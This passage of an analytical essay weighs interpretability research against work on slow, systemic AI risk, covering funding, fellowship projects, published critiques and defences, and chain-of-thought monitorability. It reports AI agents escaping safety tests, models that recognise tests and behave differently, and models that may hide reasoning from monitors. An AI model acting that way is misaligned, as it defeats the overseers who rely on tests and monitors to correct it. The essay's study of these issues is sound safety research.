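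The review has no matching staff figure for system-level work, because the reviewers deliberately left out policy, strategy, resilience and indirect risk, so it can't be used to calculate a ratio between the two sides. It does show some signs of movement toward system-level work. The 2025 edition has a new top-level category for research that starts from many interacting AI systems, which one of the reviewers called a large trend. Some interpretability work is also already aimed at the slow scenario, since one of the three works listed under pragmatic interpretability is *Agentic Interpretability: A Strategy Against Gradual Disempowerment*, by Been Kim, John Hewitt and others.

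### What trainees work on

Fellowships match newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months, so their projects give an early idea of the skills the next group of researchers will have. In December 2026, Garg collected projects and mentor streams from the public lists of four programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) for *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*. Garg labelled each by research theme and treats each project as a bet on a line of work. These bets are harder to count than papers because one project can have several themes.

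SPAR, a mentoring programme, listed 137 projects for spring 2026. In one, from Berkeley, trainees would look for internal signs of deception and power-seeking in a model and use them to halt it before it acts. The project is tagged as alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. If many projects have several tags, mechanistic interpretability could appear on 40% of them while taking up far less than 40% of trainees' time.

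Governance tags are no better as a measure of work on slow risk. For example, another SPAR project looks for regulatory precedents for screening synthetic DNA orders, so it is about institutions, but the danger it addresses is biological.

The balance between technical and governance trainees also depends on which programmes are counted. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) runs its own fellowships, and its *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes a round from January to April in which each fellow carried out a governance project. A count that leaves out such fellowships will overstate technical work's share. The technical programmes also include some governance work. At its summer 2025 symposium, MATS (2025) had a governance and strategy track, with a talk on how falling training costs could threaten global security.

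Projects also don't show where trainees go afterwards. A trainee who spends three months on probes and then joins a regulator would count as an interpretability researcher in a table of projects and as a policy specialist in a table of later jobs. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* describes a dataset of more than 600 former fellows, over 200 of them from MATS and 11 from IAPS, a policy institute. With so few from IAPS, a comparison between the two would mostly reflect which profiles the compilers had collected. The post lists as an open question how many alumni still work in AI safety one, two or three years later.

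### What Coefficient Giving pays for

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field, for example through fellowships). It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

None of these totals has a separate figure for interpretability. A MATS fellowship advertisement, *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, gives a narrower figure of more than $150 million for the technical safety team's grants in 2025. That leaves roughly $200 million for security and fieldbuilding, some of which presumably trains interpretability researchers. Two of the team's four mentors list interpretability among their subjects, but that doesn't show how they divide the money.

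The share of conference papers on interpretability cannot reliably show how much of the team's $150 million goes to it. Applying that 28% share would give $42 million, but the same method would give control about $600,000, when Redwood alone may receive more than $35 million a year.

The funder also issued a call for technical safety proposals in 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, an entry in an online database, lists planned spending of about $40 million across 21 research areas, with more available if the proposals were good enough. That averages about $1.9 million per area, but grantmakers choose among the proposals they receive, so the plan does not show what any area got.

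The large grants of 2026 are easier to interpret. The biggest is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes work on alignment theory and rigorous experiments, with a small budget for grants to others. Besides Redwood's $70 million, Coefficient Giving mentions $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and an initial $10 million for an institute that aims to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety.

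These four total more than $300 million. Neither interpretability nor slow, systemic risk is the stated main purpose of any of them, although Resolution and Redwood may well examine model internals in some projects. Epoch comes closest to focusing on systemic risk, since it is adding programmes on the economics of AI. A critic who blames interpretability for the shortage of money for systemic risk would have to explain why the biggest recent grants went mainly to other things.

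Coefficient Giving also funds AI policy, apparently outside the totals above, and has made at least one call for proposals on AI's effects on society. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes the call, which offers $10–30 million for research and policy on how advanced AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. The call excludes developing new AI tools for particular health problems. It counts as system-level because it concerns society, but a study of access to medicine may have nothing to do with people losing control of their institutions.

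### Other philanthropic and public money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mostly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, allocated about $34 million to 89 organisations in 2025. An outside analysis of the organisations' websites put the AI share at $28.2–30.6 million, depending on how one counts organisations that work in more than one area. The analysis sorts organisations only by cause, so it does not show how much of the AI money went to interpretability.

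Tallinn's stated priorities suggest that interpretability is not his main focus. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists certification of data centres, speed limits on AI development, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches. These are mostly rules for companies and governments, so they target the system level, though many would work just as well against an abrupt takeover. The list also includes AI that assists human intelligence and hardware that keeps AI under control. Tallinn's grants may not match these priorities, since an organisation can receive money for work that its funder never listed.

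In early 2025, Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, announced $10 million for 27 projects on the science of AI safety. The total covers several kinds of technical research, so it is only an upper limit on what interpretability received.

In May 2024 the UK government announced £8.5 million for systemic AI safety grants through what is now the AI Security Institute, and the first round offered up to £200,000 per project. The whole programme is worth about a fifteenth of the grant to Resolution. It uses "systemic" broadly to mean protecting society and its infrastructure as AI spreads, which covers far more than a slow loss of influence.

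Some smaller programmes target particular parts of the problem. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers around $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* supports doctoral students who study cooperation among AI systems. Each receives $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing, but nothing for tuition or living costs, so a student without other income could not use the fellowship to enter the field.

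The health call, the UK programme and the Astralis call add up to roughly $30–50 million over more than two years. This total leaves out some system-level spending, because universities and governments also fund research on labour markets, democracy and technology that nobody labels AI safety. It also isn't a total for gradual disempowerment, because the three programmes are about health, diplomacy and the protection of society in general.

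### Company and investor spending

AI companies employ many of the best-known interpretability researchers. In the conference count, Google DeepMind staff appear on 107 safety papers, OpenAI staff on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51. These numbers cover all safety subjects, and many of the papers had lead authors at other institutions, including 65 of Google DeepMind's 107.

Budgets are harder to find than papers. Eight people signed the post announcing the new direction of Nanda and colleagues' team, but that is only a rough guide to the team's size, not a headcount. Besides salaries, the work requires the company's computers and unreleased models. None of these costs appear as interpretability grants in any philanthropic total.

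Few sums can be confidently attributed to interpretability, and some of those come from investors. Goodfire, which builds tools for understanding and changing AI models, raised $50 million in April 2025 from backers including Anthropic. Investors expected a product that customers would buy, so even this money was not all for research on catastrophic risk.

Companies also fund outsiders, usually in ways that suit their own products. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for adapting models. Suggested projects include safeguards that survive later training and ways to predict when a model will start to game its reward. The credits would not help a political scientist who wanted to interview civil servants about AI.

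### Which money could move

Judging neglect requires knowing who could decide to spend the money differently. In principle, a philanthropist who wants to reduce catastrophic risk can choose between funding a study of model internals and a study of how institutions lose control, and so can a public agency whose grant programme allows both.

Most of the money that companies and investors spend on interpretability would not otherwise go to research on slow, systemic risks. If an AI company closed its interpretability team, it would probably spend the savings on other technical work or on computing. An investor who lost interest in Goodfire would look for another business to invest in. An estimate that included all this spending could make interpretability look very well funded, but it would not help much in judging how much money would be freed up if donors changed their minds.

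Even redirectable money can be tied up for years, so funders can most easily move money they have not yet promised. Redwood's recommended funding runs for two years and Epoch's for three. Resolution's grant has a base of $108 million, and a further $52 million depends on its hiring and its need for computing power. The grant also pays for specialists who could not easily switch to studying elections if the funder changed its mind.

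Much more philanthropic money may soon be available. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, that Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, projected that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compared to four or five Gates Foundations. The projection assumed that Anthropic and OpenAI would both go public, and it covers giving to all causes. If 1% went to AI safety, that would be $400 million a year, more than Coefficient Giving committed to its technical, security and fieldbuilding work in 2025.

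Anthropic has since gone public, as Chen (2026) noted in November in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*. Chen also asked what would happen to safety funding if the leading AI companies lost, say, 80% of their value within two years. One commenter on the notes thought the chance of such a fall was probably above 10%. Many of the likely donors own shares in these companies or work for them, and Chen suspects that established funders such as Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving, are also heavily exposed to AI. A crash could therefore shrink both old and new sources of money that could be redirected.

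Money is not currently the main constraint at the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, which says that a shortage of staff time limits its impact most. It has cut the number of people who must approve a typical grant, and it approved funding for the mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation. A grantmaker who knows machine learning can quickly assess a proposal for better probes, but assessing proposals on how tax systems shape political power takes someone who knows that literature. Moving money towards those proposals would mean hiring that person first.

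## The argument that studying single models misses systemic risk

Critics have made the case against interpretability in pieces. Put together, it has five steps:

1. In slow scenarios, the harm comes from incentives, from interactions among systems and from the replacement of people.
2. This harm can occur even if every AI model does what its operator intends.
3. Interpretability produces facts about single models.
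4. Facts about single models do not change the incentives.
5. So effort spent on interpretability does little against slow risk.

None of the following writers defends all five steps of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues defend the first two, but they address alignment in general. Segerie reaches a similar conclusion, mostly for other reasons. Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, objects to one branch of interpretability and recommends another.

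### Harm without a faulty model

Kulveit and colleagues come very close to stating the second step. They write that civilisation can drift away from human interests even while each AI system "successfully follows the local specification of its goals", and conclude from this that methods for aligning individual systems are "not sufficient" to prevent disempowerment.

Solving alignment could greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe even if it is not sufficient to make AI safe. Suppose, for illustration, that misaligned models have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and that obedient models have a separate 10% chance. The overall risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. Solving alignment would cut it to 10%, which is about half, but still far from safe. If obedient models are instead a tenth as likely as misaligned ones to cause a catastrophe, as Davidson guessed, solving alignment would cut the risk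 from 10.9% to 1%. Interpretability could account for only part of either reduction, since it is one of several ways to make models safer.

Kulveit and colleagues complain that concerns about misuse and abrupt takeover have motivated most work on existential risk from AI. They include governance work in this, such as rules for testing whether models have dangerous abilities. A funder who moved money from probes to such rules would therefore not address their complaint, even though the money would have moved from technical research to policy.

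Hendrycks and colleagues made a related point about the economy in 2021. They argued that even if companies had to pay for all the damage they do to others, the economy would still roughly maximise material wealth, which in their view stops tracking happiness beyond a certain point.

These arguments make the first two steps plausible for some slow catastrophes, but not all. Christiano's influence-seeking systems could spend years making themselves indispensable, and incentives would help explain why people came to depend on them, but the systems would not be doing what their operators intended.

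### What facts about a model leave out

The third step is nearly true by definition, because interpretability examines the computation inside a model. Segerie adds that a model's internals may not even explain that model's own behaviour. If a model does whatever a recipe book says, a perfect account of its computation would be "find the recipe, then follow it". Somebody would still have to read the book to learn what the model will cook. The same is largely true of an AI system that follows an agency's manual, searches the web and takes instructions from other AI systems.

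Hendrycks's 2021 agenda supports this step less than its headings might suggest. The four headings are robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, with none for interpretability, but the monitoring section covers some of the same ground. Hendrycks and colleagues call for better ways to find backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that an attacker plants during training and can trigger later. They also want tools to inspect models for unexpected abilities, and suggest trying to predict what a model can do from its weights alone.

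They rated the problems in what they called a rough sketch. The search for hidden functions got the top mark for importance, and the two systemic problems, cybersecurity and institutional decision-making, got the middle mark. Cybersecurity did better on the other two measures, how neglected a problem is and how much progress researchers could expect. So in 2021 Hendrycks did not rank systemic safety above looking for hidden dangers in models.

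The choice of headings also depended on the audience. Hendrycks explained in the Alignment Newsletter that the paper was for machine learning researchers. Hendrycks said that ideally more than a third of them would work on safety, and that attracting them required problems that would gradually build support. In a follow-up on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hendrycks added that many academic readers were not ready for a longer discussion of existential risk. The missing heading is therefore poor evidence of what Hendrycks thought about interpretability and slow catastrophe.

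A table in the agenda by Hendrycks and colleagues does support the critique. It lists the risks that each problem directly reduces. They credited the search for hidden functions with reducing faults in models and in how organisations operate them, but not the near-term risk that institutions and society will handle AI badly. They added that institutions will probably rely more on AI in future, so progress on any of the problems would eventually help institutions too. This partly anticipates the reply that overseeing AI-run institutions requires understanding AI.

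Hendrycks's better-known criticism came four years later. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that nobody can understand a complex system by starting from its smallest parts. Meteorologists, for example, do not forecast the weather by tracing every molecule in the atmosphere. Hendrycks and Hiscott apply this argument to AI models, whose small parts are neurons and circuits, rather than to society.

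One argument is that any explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind must leave out some of what an advanced model does. The model's weights fill terabytes, while such an explanation might fill a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. A terabyte is a billion kilobytes. If a paragraph could capture everything the weights do, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation will also tend to leave out the rare cases in which dangerous behaviour often appears.

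This is a good argument against expecting a short and complete account of a model, but overseers can often use a partial one. A partial account can be as short as "This model refuses people who are unlikely to appeal", which would be worth knowing even if the rest of the model remained unexplained.

Hendrycks and Hiscott want fewer resources to go to mechanistic interpretability and favour representation engineering instead. This method looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to change a model's behaviour, for example to make it more honest or harder to attack. Representation engineering, which Hendrycks has worked on, also studies one model at a time, so a funder could follow all of their advice without moving any money to system-level work.

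Although they do not draw this conclusion, their reasoning suggests that if neurons are the wrong place to start in understanding a model, single models may be the wrong place to start in understanding a society full of them. This inference has limits. Weather forecasters ignore individual molecules, but their forecasts still rest on the physics of air and water. Similarly, somebody studying how banks, landlords and benefits offices affect one another could use a rough measurement of how strongly each model reacts to a credit rating. They would not need to know which neurons produce the reaction, and might get the measurement just by testing the model.

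Safety researchers were discussing safety beyond a single model and a single user before either of Hendrycks's pieces. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an extensive 2020 commentary by Andrew Critch and David Krueger that discusses safety when AI has multiple stakeholders. Krueger later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

### When facts about a model change incentives

The fourth step is the weakest as a general claim, though Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, once made a good case for it in a remark that Segerie quotes. He argued that auditing a model doesn't change what happens to the world. If the audit finds the model safe, it would have been just as safe without the audit. If the audit finds it deadly, the careful company holds it back and somebody else releases a deadly model instead.

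This assumes that nobody else reacts to the finding. Two industrial scandals that Hendrycks and colleagues mention show why the reaction matters. Boeing took shortcuts on the 737 MAX to keep up with its competitors, and weakened inspection by putting pressure on inspectors. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Volkswagen built cars that evaded emissions tests. Governments had already made this illegal, so when investigators exposed it in 2015, it cost the company tens of billions of dollars and changed its incentives.

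Even without a law, facts can change behaviour if the person who learns them is the one the fault hurts. A benefits office has its own reasons to replace a model that lies to it. It has less reason to replace a model whose intimidating letters keep the number of appeals low, and none to replace one that faithfully carries out the budget cuts. A bank has little reason to revise a credit rule whose main victims are another agency's claimants. The critique therefore applies unevenly:

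| What goes wrong | Does the cause lie outside the model? | Does the model do what its operator intends? | Would facts about the model leave incentives unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model hides its aims | Partly | No | No, because the operator wants to stop it |
| A model pursues a slightly wrong target | Partly | Partly | Often, if the operator likes the results |
| An obedient model serves a harmful policy | Yes | Yes | Mostly, unless outsiders can act on the facts |
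| Reasonable models interact badly | Yes | Yes | Mostly, because other people bear the cost |

Outsiders can sometimes supply the incentive that operators lack. Kulveit and colleagues themselves describe AI's opacity as an obstacle to outsiders. Regulators may struggle to apply their methods for overseeing human labour. Citizens can question a human official, but an AI's decision process might be too complex for people to review, and any review might depend on more AI. If opacity weakens outside control, making models less opaque should strengthen it at least a little. How much depends on whether outsiders have access to the model and the power to act.

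Facts about models can also affect how much people delegate. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that people who cannot tell when to trust a model may defer to it too often and "cede too much control". Their remedy is calibration, meaning that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a calibrated model reports 70% confidence in each of 100 decisions, about 70 are correct. An official who knew a model was calibrated could let it decide the cases where it was nearly certain and handle the rest personally. Calibration is model-level work that could slow the loss of human influence, although it isn't a success for interpretability because it works on outputs.

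Segerie considers interpretability a roundabout way to get benefits such as cooperation. Responding to the cooperation entry in Nanda's list, Segerie wrote that anyone who wants cooperation should work on governance and public outreach, and thought that the public statement on AI risk had already produced more of it than interpretability probably ever would. Segerie did not measure the effect of either, and compared interpretability with a single, unusually prominent statement.

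### What Segerie and the defenders disagree about

Segerie's case for different priorities rests on the claim that there is "a level of coordination above which we don't die" but no such level of interpretability. This is probably right about the extremes. If all governments and companies coordinated perfectly, they could decline to build anything dangerous, whereas perfect knowledge of every model would not make anyone act on it. But a funder chooses between small increases in coordination and in interpretability. Perfect coordination may be impossible however much is spent on it, and the next grant for it might achieve nothing.

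Segerie's stated priority was to prevent misuse and grossly negligent accidents, which might come soon, so slow risk was not the main worry. In the comments on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Shah pointed out that many of the objections would apply to most attempts to build aligned models. Segerie agreed that the deeper concern was that alignment gets most of the money in AI safety while governance is comparatively neglected. Segerie explained that interpretability had been a conveniently narrow target for writing practice. One of the papers Segerie praised as useful for governance was about testing models for extreme risks. A funder could shift money as Segerie wished and still leave slow, systemic risk as underfunded as before.

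Nanda mostly endorsed the replies from Shah and Richard Ngo. Ngo thought it was a mistake to demand a detailed list of uses from basic research. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy on practical grounds. Interpretability seemed to him the most promising way to reach a principled understanding of neural networks, and he considered that reason enough to pursue it.

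Shah described interpretability research as creating new abilities that other safety methods could use. For example, in a debate between two AI systems, one might challenge the other's internal reasoning as well as its stated arguments. After a serious incident, investigators might use interpretability to work out whether the model had deceived people, exploited a badly written goal or lacked a relevant fact. Shah did not try to trace each project to a specific future use, because it is hard to predict what several more years of work will make possible.

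In their replies, neither Shah nor Ngo says much about slow risk. Shah's incident investigators would need an incident to investigate, and a gradual decline might never produce one. Ngo's argument for funding basic research on neural networks before anyone can list its uses might also apply to basic research on how institutions behave when they no longer need people. Ngo, who thinks the best opportunities for breakthroughs offer rapid feedback from reality, would probably see a difference. A researcher can change a model's activations and see the effect within minutes, but it may take years to learn whether a change in tax law has made a government less answerable to its citizens. Ngo also told Segerie that most research on coordination is shallow, meaning that it helps people act now without teaching them how to do better in the long run. Segerie promised to make the positive case for governance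 in a later post.

They disagreed less about junior researchers. Segerie reported that 14 of the 16 final projects in the June 2023 run of ARENA, an AI safety training course, were about interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as its other technical hackathons. Ngo accepted that, on these numbers, newcomers were probably giving interpretability too much weight. An organiser of the course objected that the projects were mainly meant to teach engineering and teamwork, so they were weak evidence of what people would do next.

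The same organiser had chosen interpretability over a career in finance, not over other safety research. Another commenter suspected that many junior researchers would leave alignment if they could not work on interpretability, because they found it more interesting than governance. If a shift in funding moved ten researchers out of interpretability and only three of them took up system-level work, each of the three would have to do more than 3.3 times as much good there for the shift to be worthwhile, unless the other seven also found something useful to do. Money is easier to redirect than people, since a grant for system-level work can pay economists who would never have studied neural networks.

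Segerie later became more optimistic about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and representation engineering. Segerie also acknowledged that some claims in the post had turned out wrong, but still thought it was right about priorities.

### Whether trusted models would spread faster

A more serious charge is that interpretability could make slow risk worse by giving institutions more confidence in AI. People who raise this worry usually mean false confidence. Segerie warns that researchers can easily believe they understand a model when they do not, and suspects that some safety research at large companies serves to make the development of more powerful AI look legitimate. A commenter on the post added that convincing people a system is safe is much easier than making it safe, and that interpretability researchers might accidentally help companies market their products.

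Hendrycks and Hiscott describe how saliency maps could mislead people in this way. These maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision, and they often look convincing. But in a 2020 paper, researchers found that the maps hardly changed when they set various layers of the model to random values. Hospital staff who relied on such a map might be reassured by a picture that had little to do with what the model had learned.

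Justified confidence could also speed up the replacement of people. According to Kulveit and colleagues, governments may prefer AI officials partly because, if governments can control them, they won't take bribes, build their own power or challenge orders on grounds of conscience. Better tools for inspecting and steering models would make such control easier. The law can also hold back adoption. Amodei, who favours more interpretability research, notes that some assessments must by law be explainable. A tool that produced acceptable explanations could open these assessments to AI. One can infer from these two points that successful interpretability would hasten gradual disempowerment, but neither Kulveit and colleagues nor Amodei draws that inference.

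A tool that makes AI models more reliable can reduce the harm from faulty models but increase the harm from replacing people, because it encourages adoption. Suppose 100 offices use AI to decide claims, and 10 of them have models with a hidden fault. A new inspection tool halves the fault rate to 5%, which persuades another 50 offices to automate. The number of offices with faulty models falls to 7.5 on average, and would rise above 10 only if more than 200 offices automated. But 50 more offices have lost their caseworkers, whether or not their models have faults.

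In practice, the effect on adoption may be small. Segerie noted in 2023 that no interpretability technique was publicly known to be used in leading models such as ChatGPT. Companies and the public had adopted those models anyway because they were useful and cheap. The effect is more likely to matter where the law or professional caution still keeps AI out, as in some courts, hospitals and lending decisions.

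Interpretability could also serve a purpose of laws that require explanations. A person who knows why a lender refused them can correct a mistake or challenge the reason. A tool that reveals the true reason therefore lets the applicant keep some influence over a decision that no human made. The case against interpretability is strongest when a tool produces a plausible but false explanation, because the lender can then meet the legal requirement while the applicant gains nothing.

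### Whether interpretability makes AI more capable

Segerie also argues that understanding models helps companies build more powerful ones. For example, Segerie reports that knowledge of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue patterns from earlier in a text, led to better model designs. Engineers have also made models run faster with a method very similar to the logit lens, a technique for reading off what a model would predict partway through its computation. Segerie admits that the engineers' paper does not cite the logit lens, so they may have had the idea without help from interpretability.

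This was not much evidence. Segerie also quotes Peter Barnett, who knew of only two papers in which interpretability had led to more capable language models, both from the same laboratory. Barnett was more concerned about the future. Developers have mostly improved their designs by trial and error, which gets more expensive as models grow, so they may turn to interpretability for ideas. Segerie expects developers to benefit more from it than safety researchers, because speed and accuracy are easier to measure than safety.

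The danger would grow as interpretability research succeeded. One commenter thought that fully understanding GPT-4 would be an enormous scientific advance, but worried that people with that knowledge could build such a model by hand. This worry applies mainly to the most ambitious mechanistic interpretability work, since a probe that flags requests for help with a weapon gives developers few ideas for a better model.

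More capable AI matters for slow risk mostly because it leaves less time to respond. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI will advance faster than regulators can adapt. If interpretability made AI able to run a benefits office alone a year sooner, the legislature would have a year less to decide which decisions to keep in human hands. Segerie did not estimate how large the acceleration might be. Ngo accepted that such arguments can be right in theory, but strongly opposed giving up useful work for fear that it might encourage others to do something harmful.

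System-level research could have the same side effect. To warn the public, an economist might measure which government jobs AI already does well, but the results would also give finance ministries a list of the jobs to automate first.

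## The argument that oversight must begin with understanding models

Defenders of interpretability can accept that slow catastrophes come from institutions and still reject the critique. Somebody has to oversee those institutions, they reply, and nobody can oversee an institution run on AI without knowing how the AI will behave. Written out in full, the reply has four premises:

1. People can correct a slow loss of control only if regulators, boards, auditors or voters notice it and act.
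2. To do that, they need reliable knowledge of what AI systems are disposed to do, including in situations that haven't come up yet.
3. The systems' outputs and written reasoning won't reliably supply this knowledge.
4. Examining the systems' internals can.

Like the critique, the reply has mostly been made in parts, by people with more immediate concerns. After AI agents broke out of safety tests and reached real computer systems in the summer of 2026, Verma (2026) argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that people can't control what they can't see. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) similarly argued from the same incidents that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, called for better tools to measure how safe advanced AI is. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) make the strongest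 claim in *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding*, where they want transparency about models' internals to be a basic requirement for building aligned systems. Applying these arguments to a slow loss of human influence requires a further step.

The first premise is mostly right, but people can sometimes notice a decline without knowing anything about a model. At the benefits office, a rise in the number of refused claimants who lose their homes would be a warning sign even if nobody knew the cause. A law reserving certain decisions for human officials could also slow the decline before anybody noticed it.

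The second premise is disputed, because overseers who can block every harmful action may not need to know what a model is disposed to do. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, in which the British government's AI Security Institute summarises its May 2026 report, notes that experts disagree on this. Some expect safeguards such as blocking or reversing suspicious actions to be enough, while others want stronger evidence beforehand that the model itself is aligned. Blocking seems less promising against slow harm, because no safeguard would stop a discouraging letter to one claimant.

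### Three meanings of "prerequisite"

People who call interpretability a prerequisite for oversight could mean quite different things.

| Meaning | The claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Logically necessary | Nobody can oversee AI-run institutions without understanding what happens inside the models | A case of good oversight without such understanding |
| Needed first in time | Other work on oversight will largely go to waste until researchers understand models | Useful work on oversight that can start now |
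| Merely useful | Overseers do better with this understanding than without it | Evidence that it adds nothing to cheaper methods |

If interpretability is merely useful, it has to compete for money with everything else that is useful. The other two claims make it necessary, but necessity doesn't give it priority by itself. Suppose the quality of oversight is *U × A*, where *U* is how well overseers understand the models and *A* is their ability to act on what they learn. Oversight is then worthless if either is zero. If *U* is 8 and *A* is 1, the quality is 8. One more unit of understanding raises it to 9, while one more unit of ability to act raises it to 16. These numbers are invented, but when two things are both necessary, the next dollar usually does more good if it is spent on the scarcer one.

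### How people oversee drugs and banks

Regulators have long approved drugs without knowing how they work. Since 1962, American law has required manufacturers to show in well-controlled studies that a drug works, but not how it works. The US Food and Drug Administration approved lithium for mania in 1970, and the drug's official label still lists its mechanism as unknown. Slightly too much lithium is poisonous, so doctors measure the level in patients' blood. Aspirin had been on sale for more than 70 years when the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation.

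Knowing the mechanism doesn't guarantee good oversight either. By 1973, researchers had identified the receptors that opioids act on, long before the painkiller OxyContin went on sale in the United States in 1996. Further study of the molecule would not have revealed the disaster that followed, which came from misleading marketing, careless prescribing and slow regulators.

The comparison with AI fails in an important way, because a pill can't tell whether it is in a trial. Good trials conceal who is getting the real drug because patients and doctors know they are in one. Concealing a test from an AI model is harder, and UK AISI reports that the most advanced models are increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour.

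If a model makes a harmful decision once in every 1,000 cases and testers check 3,000 cases, the chance that they see no harmful decision is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the model recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those, only 300 cases can reveal the problem, and the chance of missing it rises to 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. If the model recognises every test, more testing doesn't help. Drugs also stay the same after approval, whereas developers keep updating their models, and each new version might need its own trial.

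Banks are a closer comparison, since the people who run them know when a supervisor is looking. Supervisors can't read bankers' minds, so they rely partly on rules that work whatever the bankers intend. For example, they require a bank to fund some of its lending with its owners' money. If $8 of every $100 comes from the owners, the bank can lose that $8 through fraud, stupidity or bad luck and still repay everyone else.

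Some banks do game the tests. Anton Valukas, the court-appointed examiner in the Lehman Brothers bankruptcy, reported in 2010 that the investment bank had temporarily moved about $50 billion off its balance sheet at the ends of quarters in 2008, when it had to report its figures. A supervisor can make this trick much harder by asking for figures averaged over every day of the quarter. Volkswagen also programmed cars to detect the official emissions test and pollute less during it, and researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. In both cases, the remedy is to observe normal behaviour over a longer period. The equivalent for the benefits office would be to track what happens to the people it refuses.

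The comparison with bank supervision has limits too. Bank examiners read internal records and emails, so they can look inside the institution, though they can't read anyone's thoughts. Bankers also fear prison, and their colleagues sometimes report them, whereas an AI model has no career to protect and its colleagues may be copies of it. Measurement in the field also requires harm to show up while people can still reverse it, and a model that was waiting for the right moment would avoid causing harm that early.

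The 2008 financial crisis also exposed a weakness of examining banks one at a time. Supervisors had extensive access to individual banks but poorly understood how losses would spread between them. The United States and the European Union responded by creating bodies to watch the financial system as a whole.

So oversight in general doesn't logically require understanding a system's internals. The claim that it does is more plausible for an AI system that behaves well whenever it might be under observation and whose eventual harm would be irreversible. There, the argument depends on whether overseers have any other way to learn what the system is disposed to do.

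### Why written reasoning is becoming a weaker guide

For a while, reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer, seemed to be a convenient alternative to reading its activations. A model can do only a limited amount of computation for each fragment of text, so writing down intermediate results lets it solve harder problems. Developers wanted the better answers, but the text also gave overseers something to check for signs of trouble, usually by having another AI model read it.

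In July 2025, a large group of researchers from different organisations recommended more investment in monitoring models' chains of thought. Their paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), called the method a unique opportunity for safety but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and might not last. Six months later, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, said that models that think out loud change the old picture of AI as a black box.

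The evidence since then has mostly been discouraging. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) tracked two abilities that could make written reasoning less informative. The first is solving problems without writing anything down. If a model can plan something this way, a monitor may have nothing to read. The second is controlling what the written reasoning contains, which could let a model leave out whatever would alarm a monitor.

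OpenAI's researchers found that models reason better without written steps when they have lower perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* fragments, it is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *pᵢ*)

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Developers try to lower this number in every new generation of models, so the loss of visible reasoning may be a side effect of ordinary progress. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve reasoning without written steps. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written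 reasoning, while noting that both abilities are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability itself.

The AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion by testing models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. The accompanying blog post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026), argues that oversight matters all the more because nobody has solved alignment. OpenAI studied how developers build models and the institute studied the finished models, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence of a trend.

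The trend may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a way to train models so that their written reasoning becomes more useful to monitors. The training should improve even the least informative reasoning and leave the model's useful abilities intact. It should also avoid teaching the model to produce reasoning that looks easy to monitor but conceals what matters, though no training objective can guarantee this. The method reduces this risk by never giving the model direct feedback from a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

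Written reasoning still works as a means of oversight, and UK AISI judged in a May report that existing oversight methods largely work well on current systems. But an institution that hands over its work to AI for decades needs methods that will keep working through several generations of models. In the same report, UK AISI identified more than 20 ways oversight could deteriorate, and warned that some of the loss could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on.

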